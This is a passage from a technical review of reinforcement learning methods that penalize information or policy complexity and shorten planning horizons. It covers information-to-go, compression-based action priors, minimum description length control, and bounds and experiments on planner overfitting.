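In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani begin by comparing actions to codes. If every junction in a maze is replaced with a roundabout, where the agent either takes the next exit or continues, then every decision has two options and a route becomes a string of zeros and ones. Tishby and Polani call the length of the shortest string between two places the decision complexity of the path. When chance plays a part, they use the expected number of bits instead.

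To turn this into a cost, they take the current state and action and consider everything that follows. They measure how far the actual distribution of future states and actions departs from a default in which every step is independent of the others:

J(sₜ,aₜ) = E log [ p(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂, … | sₜ,aₜ) / ( p̂(sₜ₊₁) q(aₜ₊₁) p̂(sₜ₊₂) q(aₜ₊₂) … ) ]

Here p̂ is the uniform distribution over states, and q is the agent's action distribution averaged over p̂. J is called the information-to-go.

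In a Markov decision process, the probability of a future is a product of one-step probabilities: T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), then π(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁), then the next transition, and so on. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. If one takes the terms for the next state and action out of that sum, what remains is the information-to-go from that next state and action. So

J(s,a) = E [ log T(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′) + log π(a′|s′)/q(a′) + J(s′,a′) ]

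This recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation, with information in place of reward, so one can compute a quantity that covers the whole future by repeatedly looking one step ahead.

The term with π and q is the penalty for the agent's decisions, as in the previous section. The term with T and p̂ measures the environment's response, or how much an action narrows down the next state. In the grid with eleven open cells, any move whose outcome is certain adds log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. An action equally likely to land the agent in any cell would add nothing. Information-to-go therefore covers both the agent and the environment, from the next state onwards.

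The agent should then maximise Q(s,a) − λJ(s,a), where Q is the expected future reward alone. (Tishby and Polani minimise J − βQ, which is equivalent with β = 1/λ, and do not use a discount factor.) The best policy has the same form as the solution for a single decision:

π(a|s) ∝ q(a) exp( [Q(s,a) − λJ(s,a)] / λ )

To find it, one updates the values with the recursion, the policy with this formula, and q by averaging the policy over the states, and repeats until nothing changes. This combines value iteration with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Tishby and Polani found that it converged to a single policy at every finite β they tried, but did not prove that it always does. They present the method, which requires known transition probabilities, as a framework and do not claim that it competes with practical learning algorithms.

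The demonstration uses one maze, with a reward of −1 for each step. When the penalty on information is large, the agent moves almost at random and takes a long time to find the target. As the penalty shrinks, its routes become more direct. In the limit of zero penalty, it takes a shortest route and, if there are several, the one with the least information-to-go. Ordinary value iteration could select any of the shortest routes.

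Since successive steps are independent under the default, each move on the staircase path still adds 1 bit to the agent's total. Information-to-go lets an agent anticipate how much information its future moves will require, but does not reduce that amount when its behaviour is regular.

### A short route with many decisions and a long route with few

Suppose two routes lead from a fork to the same goal, and every step has a reward of −1. A firm choice at the fork uses 1 bit. The short route takes six steps and passes three more junctions, each requiring another bit, for a total of 4 bits. The long route takes eight steps and has no more junctions, so it uses only the first bit. With a penalty of λ per bit, the short route is worth −6 − 4λ and the long one −8 − λ.

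| Price per bit | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −8 |
| 0.5 | −8 | −8.5 |
| 0.667 | −8.67 | −8.67 |
| 1 | −10 | −9 |

The long route takes 2 more steps but uses 3 fewer bits, so it is better when the penalty per bit is more than 2/3 of the penalty per step. Either choice at the fork uses 1 bit, so penalizing only the next action's information gives the agent no reason to take the long route. The recursion includes the penalty for later bits in the value of each choice at the fork, so the agent takes the 3-bit difference into account there.

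The agent switches to the long route gradually as λ rises, because its policy is probabilistic. If the default policy gives both routes equal probability at the fork, and the agent always chooses correctly at the later junctions, the odds of taking the long route are 2^(3−2/λ) to 1. The agent takes it a third of the time when λ is 0.5, half the time when λ is 2/3, and two thirds of the time when λ is 1.

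These figures count only the agent's decisions. In a maze with 25 cells and no randomness, including the environment's response adds log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, per step. If the count stops at the goal, the short route comes to 31.9 bits and the long one to 38.2. The long route now takes both more steps and more information, so the agent should prefer the short one however heavily information is weighted. In a maze like this, the environment's part of information-to-go acts only as a fixed penalty on each step.

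It also has the odd effect of penalizing actions more when their results are predictable, in settings where outcomes are uncertain. Tishby and Polani see this as an advantage, because the agent ends up with the policy that commits it least. The decision part alone seems more useful for limiting how much an agent's decisions depend on its situation, or for making the agent easier to predict. Tishby and Polani planned to compute that part separately in later work.

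### Rewarding action sequences that compress

To make patterns cheaper, one can let the default depend on what the agent has just done. Saanum and colleagues replace the reward with

r̃ = r − λ ln[ π(aₜ|sₜ) / q(aₜ | aₜ₋τ, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

The setup is the same as in the previous section, except that q now predicts each action from the last τ actions. Once q has learned that the moves alternate on the staircase path, further moves add almost nothing to the information penalty.

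In one version of their agent, called SPAC, q is a small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. It has two layers, takes up to 20 past actions as input and learns alongside the policy. The researchers point out that such an agent gains by acting in ways that signal what it will do next. It also gains by visiting states where its actions will be predictable, a form of compensation discussed later.

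The default and the policy keep adapting to each other in SPAC, which can make learning harder. The other version, LZ-SAC, instead uses LZ4, an ordinary file compression program that shortens data by replacing repeated stretches with pointers to earlier copies. LZ-SAC penalizes each action according to how much it lengthens the compressed record of recent actions, and it keeps SAC's usual entropy bonus. Motor forces are continuous numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so LZ-SAC rounds them to two decimal places before compressing them.

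Both agents extend SAC. During training, they sample stored experiences together with the actions that preceded them, compute the modified reward, and use it to train the critic and the actor. The policy takes only the current state as input, although its penalty also depends on past actions. Giving LZ-SAC a summary of those past actions as well made little difference in the three tasks where this was tested.

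The agents trained on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to walk, swim, hop or reach. Each agent trained for a million steps with five random seeds. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE in most tasks, often ended with a higher reward, and at worst matched SAC. SPAC did best on two tasks, a swimming fish and a two-link pendulum, but earned only about 75 percent of LZ-SAC's reward with the hopping, running and walking bodies. SPAC's movements were simpler, though. In one running task, it held one joint's motor at a constant value throughout and switched others between two extremes.

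LZ-SAC's advantage over SAC does seem to come from compression. In tests on three tasks, with three seeds each, the advantage disappeared when the rounding was very coarse or very fine. With very coarse rounding, the compressed length no longer reflects how simple the behaviour is, and with very fine rounding, every sequence is equally hard to compress. SAC also did not catch up when it had less incentive to act randomly.

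Many of these tasks reward rhythmic movement, which favours a method that looks for repetition. But LZ-SAC also reached higher success rates faster in three robot arm tasks, where repetition matters less, and often solved them with a single smooth movement. In another test, the agents had to learn six control tasks from images in 100,000 steps. LZ-SAC averaged 601, against 546 for SAC with the same image processing and 560 for CURL, a method that also trains a separate representation of the images. LZ-SAC had the best score in three of the six tasks, but on the running cheetah it scored 307 and SAC scored 396.

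The clearest evidence that these behaviours are regular comes from tests in which the agents stopped receiving information about the state partway through an episode. The policy chose the first 15 actions as usual, and the default then generated the rest from past actions alone. SPAC's transformer generally did best. Actions sampled according to how well LZ4 could compress them did nearly as well in the cheetah and walker running tasks, and better than the defaults of SAC and MIRACLE, which have no memory. In the fish task, the transformer did worse than random actions when the policy chose the first 15 actions, but better when it chose the first 25.

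The researchers also measured how much reward each agent earned per bit. They made the policies deterministic and counted bits as the entropy of individual actions, ignoring their order. SPAC had the highest ratio in five of the eight tasks, LZ-SAC in two and SAC in one. This shows that SPAC's policies were simple by the per-step measure from the previous section, but it does not directly measure the simplicity of its action sequences. A high ratio can also come from a modest reward and very few bits. For policies that keep their randomness, the paper's appendix is inconsistent about which agent is most efficient, giving SPAC in the text and LZ-SAC in a figure caption.

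The evidence on robustness is weaker. When the researchers added noise to the observations in seven of the tasks, LZ-SAC earned the most reward at every noise level, but it had also earned the most without noise. LZ-SAC kept 20 percent of its noise-free reward and SAC kept 17 percent, while SPAC and MIRACLE lost a smaller share of theirs than LZ-SAC did. In an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, LZ-SAC kept 28 percent and SAC kept 30 percent. Because the order of LZ-SAC and SAC reversed between versions, the difference is too small to show that compression itself protects against noise.

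A further problem is that a good enough sequence model could learn to predict very complicated behaviour. The agent would then receive almost no penalty for that behaviour, even though it was simple only relative to a complicated default. Saanum and colleagues suggest penalizing the description length of the sequence model too.

### Charging for the default policy as well

Minimum description length control, the two-policy method that the opening section introduced, already includes such a penalty. Its objective is

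maximise E[reward] − λ₁ D(π‖π₀) − λ₂ L(π₀)

where π is the flexible policy that chooses the actions, π₀ is the default policy and L(π₀) is the length of its description. The name comes from a principle in statistics, by which the best model of some data is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Here the "data" is the agent's own behaviour.

Unlike the defaults so far, π₀ can respond to the state. A rule in the default adds to the description length once, however often the agent uses it, while a departure from the default adds a penalty every time. Suppose that a rule takes 50 bits to describe and saves half a bit per decision. If both kinds of bits count equally, the rule is worth including once the agent expects to use it for more than 100 decisions. The actual algorithm doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because Moskovitz and colleagues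 average the description penalty over the network's weights instead of adding up the bits.

Both policies are recurrent neural networks of the same size, with the same inputs. The flexible network learns by an actor-critic method in which the penalty for departing from the default replaces the usual entropy bonus. The default network learns to imitate the flexible one on stored experience. The noise on its weights, used as a proxy for description length, limits how much it can encode, so it learns the most common behaviours and leaves out the exceptions. In most of the simulations, λ₁ was 0.1 and λ₂ was 1.

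Experiments on four tasks varied the weight on the default's complexity. A high weight made the default almost uniform, so the flexible network had to depart from it often. The default was nearly always right when the weight was low, but it was much more complex. The unweighted sum of the default's complexity and the flexible network's departure from it was lowest at a weight of 1. The default network's training counts these two terms equally at that weight, so the result shows that the training works as intended, but not that the agent gets better at its tasks.

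The faster learning of new goals described in the opening section is better evidence of a benefit. The test used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. The researchers placed the goals in a pattern like the dark squares of a chessboard, then moved them to the light squares after 40,000 episodes. The comparison agent also had a default policy but no penalty on that policy's complexity, so the test isolates the effect of the penalty. In tests with a simulated walker that learned to stand, walk and run in varying order, the penalized agent also learned running sooner the more tasks it had already practised. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2023) develops the method further for learning many tasks and derives performance guarantees.

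#### Removing the flexible network

In another version of the four-room task, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should reach. The goal was in the top left corner in 90 percent of episodes and in the bottom right in the other 10 percent. After 30,000 episodes, the complete agent could reach the rarer goal from any starting point when cued. With the flexible network removed, the default alone chose the actions, and the agent went to the more frequent goal regardless of the cue.

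The default network received the same inputs as the flexible one, including the cue, but learned to ignore the cue. An added layer that shows which inputs the network uses made this visible. A rough calculation shows why it happened. In a cell where the two goals call for different moves, a default that ignores the cue and matches the average gives the common move a probability of 0.9. The flexible policy then departs from it by 0.15 bits when the common goal is cued and by 3.32 bits when the rare one is, an average of 0.47 bits per decision. Using the cue would save those bits but require a longer description, and with these weights the saving was evidently not worth it.

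The evidence for this result is a set of example paths, with no reported success rates. Still, the result illustrates an important limit of the method. The penalty made the default simple, but the agent as a whole could still pursue either goal because the flexible network held what the default left out. Measuring only the default's complexity would therefore misrepresent what the agent can do.

#### Habits and avoidance

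Penalizing departures from a learned default can also make an agent slow to change. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent to press a lever for reward, then gave the reward whether it pressed or not. The longer the original training had lasted, the longer the agent kept pressing. The default had learned to press the lever, and the flexible policy was penalized for departing from it. The effect was weaker when the researchers removed the default.

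The agent also learned to prefer an easier version of the Stroop task, a psychology test in which people see colour words printed in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink. It had practised reading far more often, so its default policy was to read the word whatever the instructions were. To name the ink when the two differed, the flexible policy had to override that default. Given a choice between a version where word and ink conflicted 90 percent of the time and one where they conflicted 10 percent of the time, the agent came to prefer the second. Like taking the long route with few junctions, this choice reduced the need to override the default.

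### Charging for observations the agent did not expect

Instead of its actions, one can charge an agent for the information it takes in. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine did this in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). Their agent has an encoder e, which turns each observation into a compressed code z, and the policy chooses actions from that code. A learned model m predicts each code from the previous code and action. The reward after the charge is

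r̃ = r − λ ln[ e(zₜ|sₜ) / m(zₜ|zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

On average, the difference between the code the agent gets from an observation and the code its model predicted reduces the agent's reward. The encoder, the model and the policy all learn to increase this modified reward. If the model predicts a stretch of the route perfectly, the observations there don't reduce the reward, and the agent could continue using only its predictions.

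In the eleven-cell grid, Tishby and Polani's information-to-go adds 3.46 bits for every move with a certain outcome, because its default does not depend on where the agent was. With an accurate model as the default, the same move adds zero. An agent under this charge therefore benefits from predictable surroundings, while information-to-go penalizes them. A complicated series of actions also adds nothing to the charge, as long as the model can predict what the agent will observe.

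This kind of penalty on information does not limit how complex the model itself can be, just as SPAC's penalty does not limit the complexity of its sequence model. An agent with a large and accurate world model can incur a very small penalty and still behave in complicated ways.

Saanum and colleagues used robust predictable control as a baseline in their eight control tasks. It worked better with a smaller penalty on information than the other agents used. It learned more slowly than LZ-SAC in most tasks and did not have the highest reward per bit in any. The reward-per-bit comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because Saanum and colleagues counted bits in the agents' actions, whereas this method saves bits on observations. They also note that compression with a learned model lowered reward but raised reward per bit both for SPAC and in Eysenbach and colleagues' results. They attribute SPAC's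 lower reward to having to learn its default from scratch. In a test with three seeds, SPAC learned faster and got more reward when it used a transformer that they had pretrained on LZ-SAC's actions and then kept fixed.

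## Shortening the planning horizon

The penalties in the last two sections apply to the policy. A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. Engineers have long done this to save computation, accepting some loss of reward. But when the agent has learned its world model from limited data, a shorter horizon can also increase reward.

### Three ways to look less far ahead

A cap on search depth stops the planner after a fixed number of simulated steps. The planner then either ignores later rewards or estimates them with a value function. A lower planning discount γ_p keeps the later steps but gives their rewards less weight. Only the planner uses γ_p, and the resulting policy is still evaluated with the task's own discount γ. For agents that train on simulated experience, a shorter rollout limits how far each simulation runs. Such an agent starts from a state it has visited, simulates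 a few steps with its world model, and learns from them as if they had happened.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies three moves away and a reward of 2 lies ten moves away in another direction, and collecting either ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, they are worth 0.98 and 1.83, so the agent should choose the larger one. A planner that searches only nine moves deep, with no value function, goes to the nearer reward because it can't reach the larger one in its search. A planner with γ_p at 0.9 also goes to the nearer reward, because it values that reward at 0.81 and the larger one at 0.77. If the nearer reward is removed, the planner with the lower discount walks the ten moves to the remaining one, while the depth-limited planner assigns every move the same value.

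Rollouts become less accurate as they get longer because errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right in 60 percent of rollouts and fifty in a row in 8 percent. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that earlier results conflict. Long rollouts lowered performance in some settings, while in others performance kept rising with search depth.

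### Planner overfitting

The simplest way to use a learned model is to treat it as correct and follow the policy that is optimal in it, an approach called certainty equivalence. But the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, whether that prediction is accurate or inflated by model errors.

Suppose a distant state offers ten actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 half of the time and nothing otherwise. If the agent has tried each action twice, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeded both times, so that the model estimates its reward as 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the highest, which is usually too high. Suppose the state is five moves away and the agent could instead take a sure reward of 0.7 now. With a planning discount γ_p of 0.99, the planner values going to the distant state at 0.95 and chooses it, though it is really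 worth 0.48. With γ_p at 0.9, the planner values it at 0.59 and takes the 0.7. But it would also take the 0.7 if the action really did always work, and would then lose 0.25.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. Ha and Schmidhuber's policies that stopped simulated monsters from firing are an extreme case. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed the same pattern in small random tasks where the agent estimated its model from 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state. As γ_p increased, the policy's score in the agent's model kept improving, while its score in the real task rose and then fell.

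### The bound, term by term

Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward certainty equivalence can lose. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that the agent knows the reward function, and that it has estimated the transitions from n samples of every state-action pair. The loss is the gap between the best policy and the planner's policy, both scored in the real task with the real γ, in whichever state makes the gap largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

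loss ≤ R_max (γ − γ_p) / [(1−γ)(1−γ_p)] + [2R_max / (1−γ_p)²] √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_p.

The shortsightedness term, before the plus sign, equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ_p), and is zero when γ_p equals γ. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the policy collects the maximum reward at every step and the planner's discount leaves out as much of that reward as possible.

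The rest is the model-error term. Its square root bounds the error in the estimated model and halves when the agent has four times as much data. The logarithm appears because the guarantee must hold for every state, action and candidate policy at once. In the multiplier, one factor of 1/(1−γ_p) accounts for how much reward a wrong prediction about the next state can affect, and the other accounts for the fact that the error can recur at every step. The 2 is needed because the planner may overestimate the value of the policy it picks and underestimate the value of the best one.

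With γ at 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the terms are as follows.

| γ_p | Effective horizon | Shortsightedness term | Multiplier on model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |

Lowering γ_p from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the multiplier on model error by 100, but it raises the shortsightedness term to 90, when the most the agent can lose is 100. The bound is nearly worthless as a guarantee. With 10 states, 2 actions, 25 samples per state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss at γ_p = 0.99 is about 10,400. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with similar amounts of data, the average loss was below 5.

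The bound is still informative about the direction in which to move. Write h for the planner's effective horizon and e for the square root. If one ignores the slow growth of |Π|, the bound is

100 − h + 2h²e

which is smallest at h = 1/(4e). Shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 99 adds 1 to the shortsightedness term but removes 398 from the multiplier on model error. It therefore pays unless e is below about 0.0025, which in the 10-state task takes around a million samples per pair.

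The real loss has the same two sources. A short planning horizon causes some loss even with a perfect model, and model errors add more, usually in an amount that grows with the horizon. More data reduces only the loss from model errors. The best γ_p should therefore be below γ when data are scarce and rise as data accumulate, even if the bound overstates both losses. But the bound can't be used to find the best γ_p, because it overstates the two losses by different amounts in different tasks.

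Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for 10-state tasks and report that a discount factor strictly between 0 and γ minimizes it only for about 50,000 to 900,000 samples. The upper figure fits the formula, but the lower one seems too high, since the formula gives a best horizon of roughly 20 steps at 50,000 samples. Either way, these numbers are far above the amounts of data at which shorter horizons help in practice.

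### How many policies could be best

Jiang and colleagues describe γ_p as a control on the complexity of the policies the planner chooses among. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transitions. When γ_p is zero, only the immediate reward matters, so the count is 1 (if no state has actions tied for the highest immediate reward). The count never falls as γ_p grows, and at a high enough γ_p it is at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

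The proof that the count never falls starts with any task in which a policy is optimal and adds a chance of staying put at each step. If the agent stays where it is 91 percent of the time, a task with a discount of 0.9 becomes one with a discount of 0.99. Every policy's value is then ten times as large, so the same policy is still best. The proof that the count can reach its maximum uses a task with a good state and a worse one. Every action that a given policy recommends leads to the good state for ever, while every other action leads to the worse one. If the discount is close enough to 1, that policy is optimal, however arbitrary its recommendations.

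Arumugam and colleagues tested whether the number of possible optimal policies grows gradually with γ_p, since a sudden jump near γ_p = 1 would make γ_p a poor control. For a fixed reward function, they drew random transitions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number found grew gradually, roughly as 11e^γ_p − 10, from 1 at γ_p = 0 to about 20 at γ_p = 1. The figure near γ_p = 1 must be an undercount, because Jiang and colleagues' construction already gives 256 for almost any such task. Random draws rarely produce the contrived transitions that construction needs.

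In the bound, though, the number of policies matters much less than the horizon. It appears inside a logarithm and a square root, so going from 1 policy to all 1,024 raises the model-error term by only 43 percent in the 10-state task, while increasing the horizon from 1 to 100 multiplies that term by 10,000.

The number of candidate policies also differs from policy complexity, which is the mutual information between states and actions. The logarithm of that number gives the bits needed to identify the policy the planner chose, which is 10 bits if all 1,024 policies are possible. In the opening section's task with 1,024 buttons, a planner with γ_p at zero has only one candidate policy, but that policy has a complexity of 10 bits per decision. A planner with a long horizon may choose among every possible policy and settle on "always go up", which has zero complexity. Shortening the horizon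 therefore makes the planner's choice less sensitive to its data, but does not necessarily make its behaviour depend less on the state.

Another weakness of the count is that it relies on a known reward function. If the rewards could vary as well, every policy could be optimal at every γ_p. Jiang and colleagues give another bound for that case, based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They found in 10,000 random tasks that this measure rises with γ_p, but did not prove it.

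### Experiments with small tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and a γ of 0.99. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. For each task they generated 1,000 datasets of each size, from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions, and planned with eleven values of γ_p. The best γ_p increased with the amount of data in almost every task, as predicted. It averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, so the best effective horizon was less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

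A depth cap had a similar effect in RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting. UCT, which plans by sampling simulated futures from the current state, had a correct model but a limited number of samples. An intermediate depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. An incomplete search of a correct model can evidently harm planning in the same way as a flawed model.

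One can choose γ_p without access to the real task by building a model from part of the data and testing its policies in a model built from the rest. Jiang and colleagues did this with three-way splits and came close to the best fixed γ_p at every data size. They warn that the test is biased, because a model built from little data contains less randomness than the real task, which can make a shortsighted policy look better than it is.

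These random tasks suit short horizons. With five possible next states out of ten after every move, the present action has little influence on where the agent is a few moves later, so ignoring the distant future costs little. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, made this precise for a planner with a correct model. Let D be half the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state, so that D is 0 if actions never affect what comes next and 1 if they can lead to entirely different states. Let K be the largest difference in value between two states at γ_p. The loss from shortsightedness is then at most

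D K (γ − γ_p) / [(1−γ)(1 − γ(1−D))]

This is 90, the same as before, when γ is 0.99, γ_p is 0.9, D is 1 and K is at its maximum of 10. It falls to 16.5 if D drops to 0.1 and K to 2. If D is zero, a planner loses nothing by ignoring the future.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten this result by comparing only the actions on which the shortsighted and farsighted policies disagree. They also add a matching bound for model error. Their bound was lower than Jiang and colleagues' original in most of the random tasks they sampled, but computing it requires knowing the real task.

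They also studied agents that cannot fully see their state. They took 10,000 random 10-state tasks, made groups of states look identical, and found the discount above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states, and it was zero when all of them looked the same. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, they trained PPO agents at five discounts, with ten agents for each combination of discount and sensor noise. The highest discount, 0.98, was best with accurate sensors, but a lower one could do better with moderate noise. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. PPO has no world model, so a lower discount can also help agents that don't plan.

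### Planning as if one's own actions were unreliable

Planner overfitting depends on following a plan exactly, so Arumugam and colleagues computed plans as if the agent would, with probability ε, take a random action instead of the chosen one. This lowers the value of apparent opportunities in the model that take many specific moves to reach. With two actions and ε at 0.3, each move goes as intended 85 percent of the time, and a sequence of ten moves does so about 20 percent of the time.

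They first prove a general result, which applies to any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best one in the set, plus twice the largest error that the model makes in valuing any policy in the set. Enlarging the set can only reduce the gap, and can only increase the largest error. For noisy policies, the gap is at most

R_max ε / [(1−γ)(1 − γ(1−ε))]

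This nearly equals the shortsightedness term for a planning discount of γ_p = γ(1−ε). For example, when γ = 0.99, noise of about 9 percent corresponds to γ_p = 0.9. The value here is then 90.9, and the shortsightedness term is 90.

Experiments on the same kind of random tasks supported this. An intermediate ε gave the smallest loss, and the best ε fell as the data increased. The plot was nearly a mirror image of the one for γ_p. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that noise works by shortening the effective horizon, since a chain of partly random actions makes distant states less predictable and so less important to the plan. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) derives a related result for tasks without a discount factor. In these tasks, a penalty on the policy creates an effective horizon, and the influence of whatever lies beyond the planner's depth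 shrinks by a constant factor every fixed number of steps.

### Smaller policy networks in Lunar Lander

A designer can also restrict the set of policies directly, by using a smaller policy network. Arumugam and colleagues tried this in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft with three thrusters has to land gently. They recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each from an agent that was learning the task, and used them to train a world model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Then they trained new policies entirely inside that model. Each policy network had one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and they averaged the results over 40 runs.

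As the policy network grew, its score inside the model kept improving, but its performance in the real environment fell once it had more than about 250 units. A high γ_p produced the same divergence in the random tasks, although every planner here used the same horizon.

The result comes from one task, one world model and one amount of data, so it doesn't show whether a better model would have supported a larger policy. Arumugam and colleagues also didn't measure how much state information the policies used, and network size doesn't determine that amount.

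### Search depth in MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is among the deep agents that rely most on search. It learns a world model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not what it will see next. For each decision it runs a number of simulations. Each simulation follows promising actions through a tree of imagined states, adds a new state at the end and evaluates it with a value network. MuZero then trains its policy network to favor the actions that the search visited most. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, reports training the model over five imagined steps and suggests that models help most in tasks that need precise planning.

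Hamrick and colleagues tested modified versions of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small Pac-Man-like game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three robot control tasks. They scored each version on a scale from 0 (an untrained network) to 100 (full MuZero).

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
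| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search is mostly useful while the agent is learning. A trained agent kept about nine tenths of its score without search at test time, although test-time search was important in Go and in Acrobot, a swinging robot arm.

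They then capped the search tree at depths of 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps, keeping the number of simulations the same, and measured how well the resulting policy network played without search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with a depth of two learned reasonably well. Deeper trees helped overall in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, and hurt in the small Pac-Man game. The number of simulations mattered more. Increasing it helped in every task at first, but too many lowered performance in several.

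Limiting the search to a depth of two restricts MuZero less than it might seem, because the value network still estimates the return beyond that depth and the discount factor stays the same. These experiments therefore do not test whether MuZero could succeed with a short effective horizon.

Hamrick and colleagues show that planner overfitting can come from more than the world model. When trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, their median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, which could reflect accumulated model errors. But performance collapsed when the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator and the usual search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those the policy network suggests. The value network was inaccurate for actions the agent rarely took, and the search selected actions whose values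 the network overestimated. In the small Pac-Man game with new mazes, even the usual search with a perfect simulator eventually got worse as the number of simulations increased, though only at 3,125 per move, compared with 125 for the learned model.

### What a lower discount does to the world model

*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that planning with a lower discount factor γ_p gives the same optimal policy as planning with the original γ in an altered world model. In the altered model, each move has a probability (γ − γ_p)/γ of sending the agent to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of its current state and action. With γ at 0.99 and γ_p at 0.9, this happens on average once in eleven moves. These jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so they can change which action is best only by reducing the weight on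 the future that follows from ordinary moves.

Seen this way, using a lower discount factor means assuming that different actions have more similar consequences than the data suggest. It is also equivalent to mixing imaginary observations with the agent's real ones, and *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the formula for how many. In the same example, each state-action pair gets one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action tried 1,000 times gets 100 and an action tried 10 times gets one. This is backwards, because the agent needs the most caution where it has the least data. Rathnam and colleagues found that giving every pair the same number of imaginary observations worked better across the environments they tested, and they derive a method that sets the number separately for each pair.

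*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning rules that don't use a world model, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training loss. How much this helps depends on the amount of data, how the data are distributed over states, and how quickly the starting state stops affecting which states the agent visits.

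Another reason to avoid very high discount factors in deep learning is that training becomes unstable. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the control algorithm TD3 failed when the discount factor rose above 0.99, even though the episodes had a fixed length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also reports that larger discount factors cover long horizons better but make learning less stable. An improvement after lowering the discount factor therefore does not prove that the agent had been overfitting.

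### Choosing the horizon

If the best horizon depends on the quality of the model, it should change as the agent learns. *POMRL* (2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned about their transitions. The best effective horizon was longer when the agent had more data from the current task or started with a more accurate model.

A single horizon for the whole task may also be too crude, since a model can be accurate in some places and poor in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns to estimate how much error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where there is less. It learned policies more efficiently than baselines with and without a model. *AdaGamma* (2026) similarly replaces the global discount with one that depends on the state. François-Lavet, Precup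 and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, hedge in another way. Their agent adds up its estimates from every search depth between zero and a maximum, so an error that appears only in deep searches has less influence on the choice. (An agent can also decide for itself how deeply to search, if each simulated step has a price.)

All of these methods need some measure of how good the model is, and one-step prediction error can be misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model, whose one-step errors span a sevenfold range, on a task called TwoRoom. Over a short horizon, the more accurate models planned better. Over a longer one, the two most accurate models did worse than random actions, typically because they overshot, and the least accurate model was by far the best. In a comparison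 with one of the other models, it succeeded in 23 episodes where that model failed and failed in only 2 where that model succeeded. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used as input, which could explain the result instead, and three models on one task are not enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, setting the horizon by one-step accuracy would have given the longest horizon to a model that planned poorly over long horizons.

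## Charging the agent for planning

A fixed horizon limit applies to every decision, important or not. If planning carries a penalty instead, the agent can look ahead when that is likely to improve its choice and act immediately otherwise. To do this, it needs an estimate of the value of further planning.

### What it is worth to find out

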